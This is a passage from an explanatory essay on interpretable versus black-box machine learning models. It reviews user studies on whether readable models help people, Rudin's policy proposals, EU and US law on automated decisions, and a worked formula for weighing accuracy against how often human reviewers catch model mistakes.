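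Rudin's alternative, using an interpretable model instead, is also less available for language models. A lender can replace a black box with a GAM, but nobody has built an interpretable language model that matches the best ones. Barez and colleagues expect post-hoc analysis of ordinary networks to remain important for some time because those are the networks in use. They also point out that the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested.

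### Whether readable models help people

The philosophical argument depends on people being able to use a readable model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, most of whom estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help.

The models were linear regressions with either two features or eight. Some participants saw the weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only the prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the models' rounded predictions nearly always matched, so any difference between groups came from how they presented the model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on 10 apartments and then judged 12 more. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction,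 and then estimated the price themselves. A comparison group had no model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people with a hidden eight-feature model followed theirs, even though on ordinary apartments people would have done better to accept the prediction than to adjust it.

The last apartment tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't. The result held in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

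The other two experiments suggest an explanation. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups in catching mistakes disappeared. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms helped people correct the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did significantly worse. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. If so, warning users about unusual cases may help them more than showing them the weights.

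The study covers only lay people, linear models and house prices. It also gives an example in favour of readable models, since the researchers designed the misleading apartment by looking at the weight the model gave to bathrooms, which they write would have been harder with a black box. So transparency helped the people who examined the model in advance, but not the people who used it one case at a time.

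Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, in *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), ran one study with 168 people who worked in school education and another with 168 who worked in property. The first group saw models that predicted which students would fail, and the second saw models that predicted which houses were worth at least $645,000. Each participant saw one readable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, with or without SHAP explanations. They had to predict each model's output for one case and name that model's most important feature overall.

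Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between readable models and black boxes on either task, and participants rated the readable models as more confusing. Participants did especially badly on the second task with the housing tree. No more than 30 of the 76 people who saw the tree chose the same answer, so at least 60% were wrong. Many chose the feature at the top of the tree. About 85% of those who saw the black box with SHAP chose correctly.

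This is weaker evidence for black boxes than it sounds. Everyone, including those who saw a black box without SHAP, received a ranking of the features, so the second task largely tested whether people used the ranking. Each participant did each task only once per model, which makes a moderate difference hard to detect. Teachers can often guess from a student's earlier grades whether a model will predict that the student will fail, without knowing anything about the model. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some people misunderstood the second task and named the most important feature for that case.

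Neither study tested what was done in the pneumonia project, where doctors inspected a whole model before anyone relied on it. The studies give good reason to doubt that showing a busy user the formula will prevent mistakes, but little reason to doubt that experts can find faults by studying it.

### Rudin's proposals and current law

Rudin proposes two policies. The stronger one would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model with the same performance exists. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem.

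The ban would probably rule out selling a secret score that predicts reoffending, but it would allow Mirai, which predicts breast cancer better than its interpretable version. Regulators would have to decide how close two models' performance must be to count as "the same". Rudin warns that applying the ban too broadly could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a public model, since they couldn't charge for each prediction.

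The reporting rule is easier to enforce and leaves the choice to the buyer. But a company could make its black box look better by fitting the readable model carelessly. Rudin answers that others could criticise the comparison, but they would need access to the data to do so effectively.

European Union law requires explanations of some automated decisions but doesn't require interpretable models. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Rudin wrote, it was unclear whether that information had to be faithful to the model. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula isn't enough, but telling people how far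 different personal data would have changed the result may be. A lender could meet that standard by querying a black box with altered data.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring. Systems must be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and people significantly affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Most of these rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, in some cases to December 2027.

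The United States has no general federal law that requires interpretable models. Some rules for particular fields require reasons or encourage transparency:

- **Credit.** Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applicants who are refused credit have a right to the specific reasons. A lender may use a black box if it can state those reasons accurately.
- **Medicine.** The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers an incentive to make such software readable.
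- **Sentencing.** In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS despite its secrecy, provided that they receive written warnings about its limits and the score doesn't determine the sentence.

### Deciding whether to accept a loss of accuracy

If a readable model is as accurate as the best black box on a fair test, the analyst should use the readable model. The choice is harder when a gap remains, because people may catch more of one model's mistakes than the other's. Let $e$ be the share of cases that a model gets wrong, $c$ the share of those mistakes that people catch, and $h$ the share of correct predictions that people wrongly overturn. The share of decisions that end up wrong is

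$$E=e(1-c)+(1-e)h.$$

The analyst should choose the model with the lower $E$. In Bell and colleagues' housing data, the best black box was right 89% of the time and logistic regression 88%. The table compares the two models for 1,000 houses, assuming that staff catch 10% of the black box's mistakes and 25% of logistic regression's, and overturn 1% of each model's correct predictions. These staff rates are invented to illustrate the comparison.

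| | Black box | Logistic regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong predictions | 110 | 120 |
| Mistakes caught | 11 | 30 |
| Correct predictions overturned | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong decisions in the end | 108 | 99 |

The readable model leads to fewer wrong decisions despite its lower accuracy. But if being able to read it made staff overconfident, so that they overturned 3% of its correct predictions, it would lead to 116 wrong decisions, more than the black box. The experiments with apartment prices show that this is a real risk, and that staff can even catch a smaller share of the readable model's errors. An organisation should therefore have its own staff use each model on past cases with known outcomes, and measure how often they catch wrong predictions and overturn correct ones.

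The size of the accuracy loss matters too. Tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, and for a list of that length Bell and colleagues report that the best black box leads by seven points in precision, the share of listed houses that are above the price threshold. That figure looks doubtful. About a quarter of all houses are above the threshold, so the share of them that the list includes should be almost the same as its precision, but the black box leads by only three points on that measure. If the gap in the worked example were three points instead of one, staff would have to catch about 29% of the readable model's mistakes to break even.

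Counting mistakes equally is reasonable for house inspections but not for pneumonia, where sending a high-risk patient home is far worse than admitting a low-risk one. In such cases the analyst should weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does. The analyst should also count it in the readable model's favour that experts can find and repair faults such as the asthma term before deployment, even if the repairs lower its test accuracy. If the black box still has the lower expected harm, the organisation can use it, publish the readable model's accuracy beside it, and answer people's questions by querying the black box directly.
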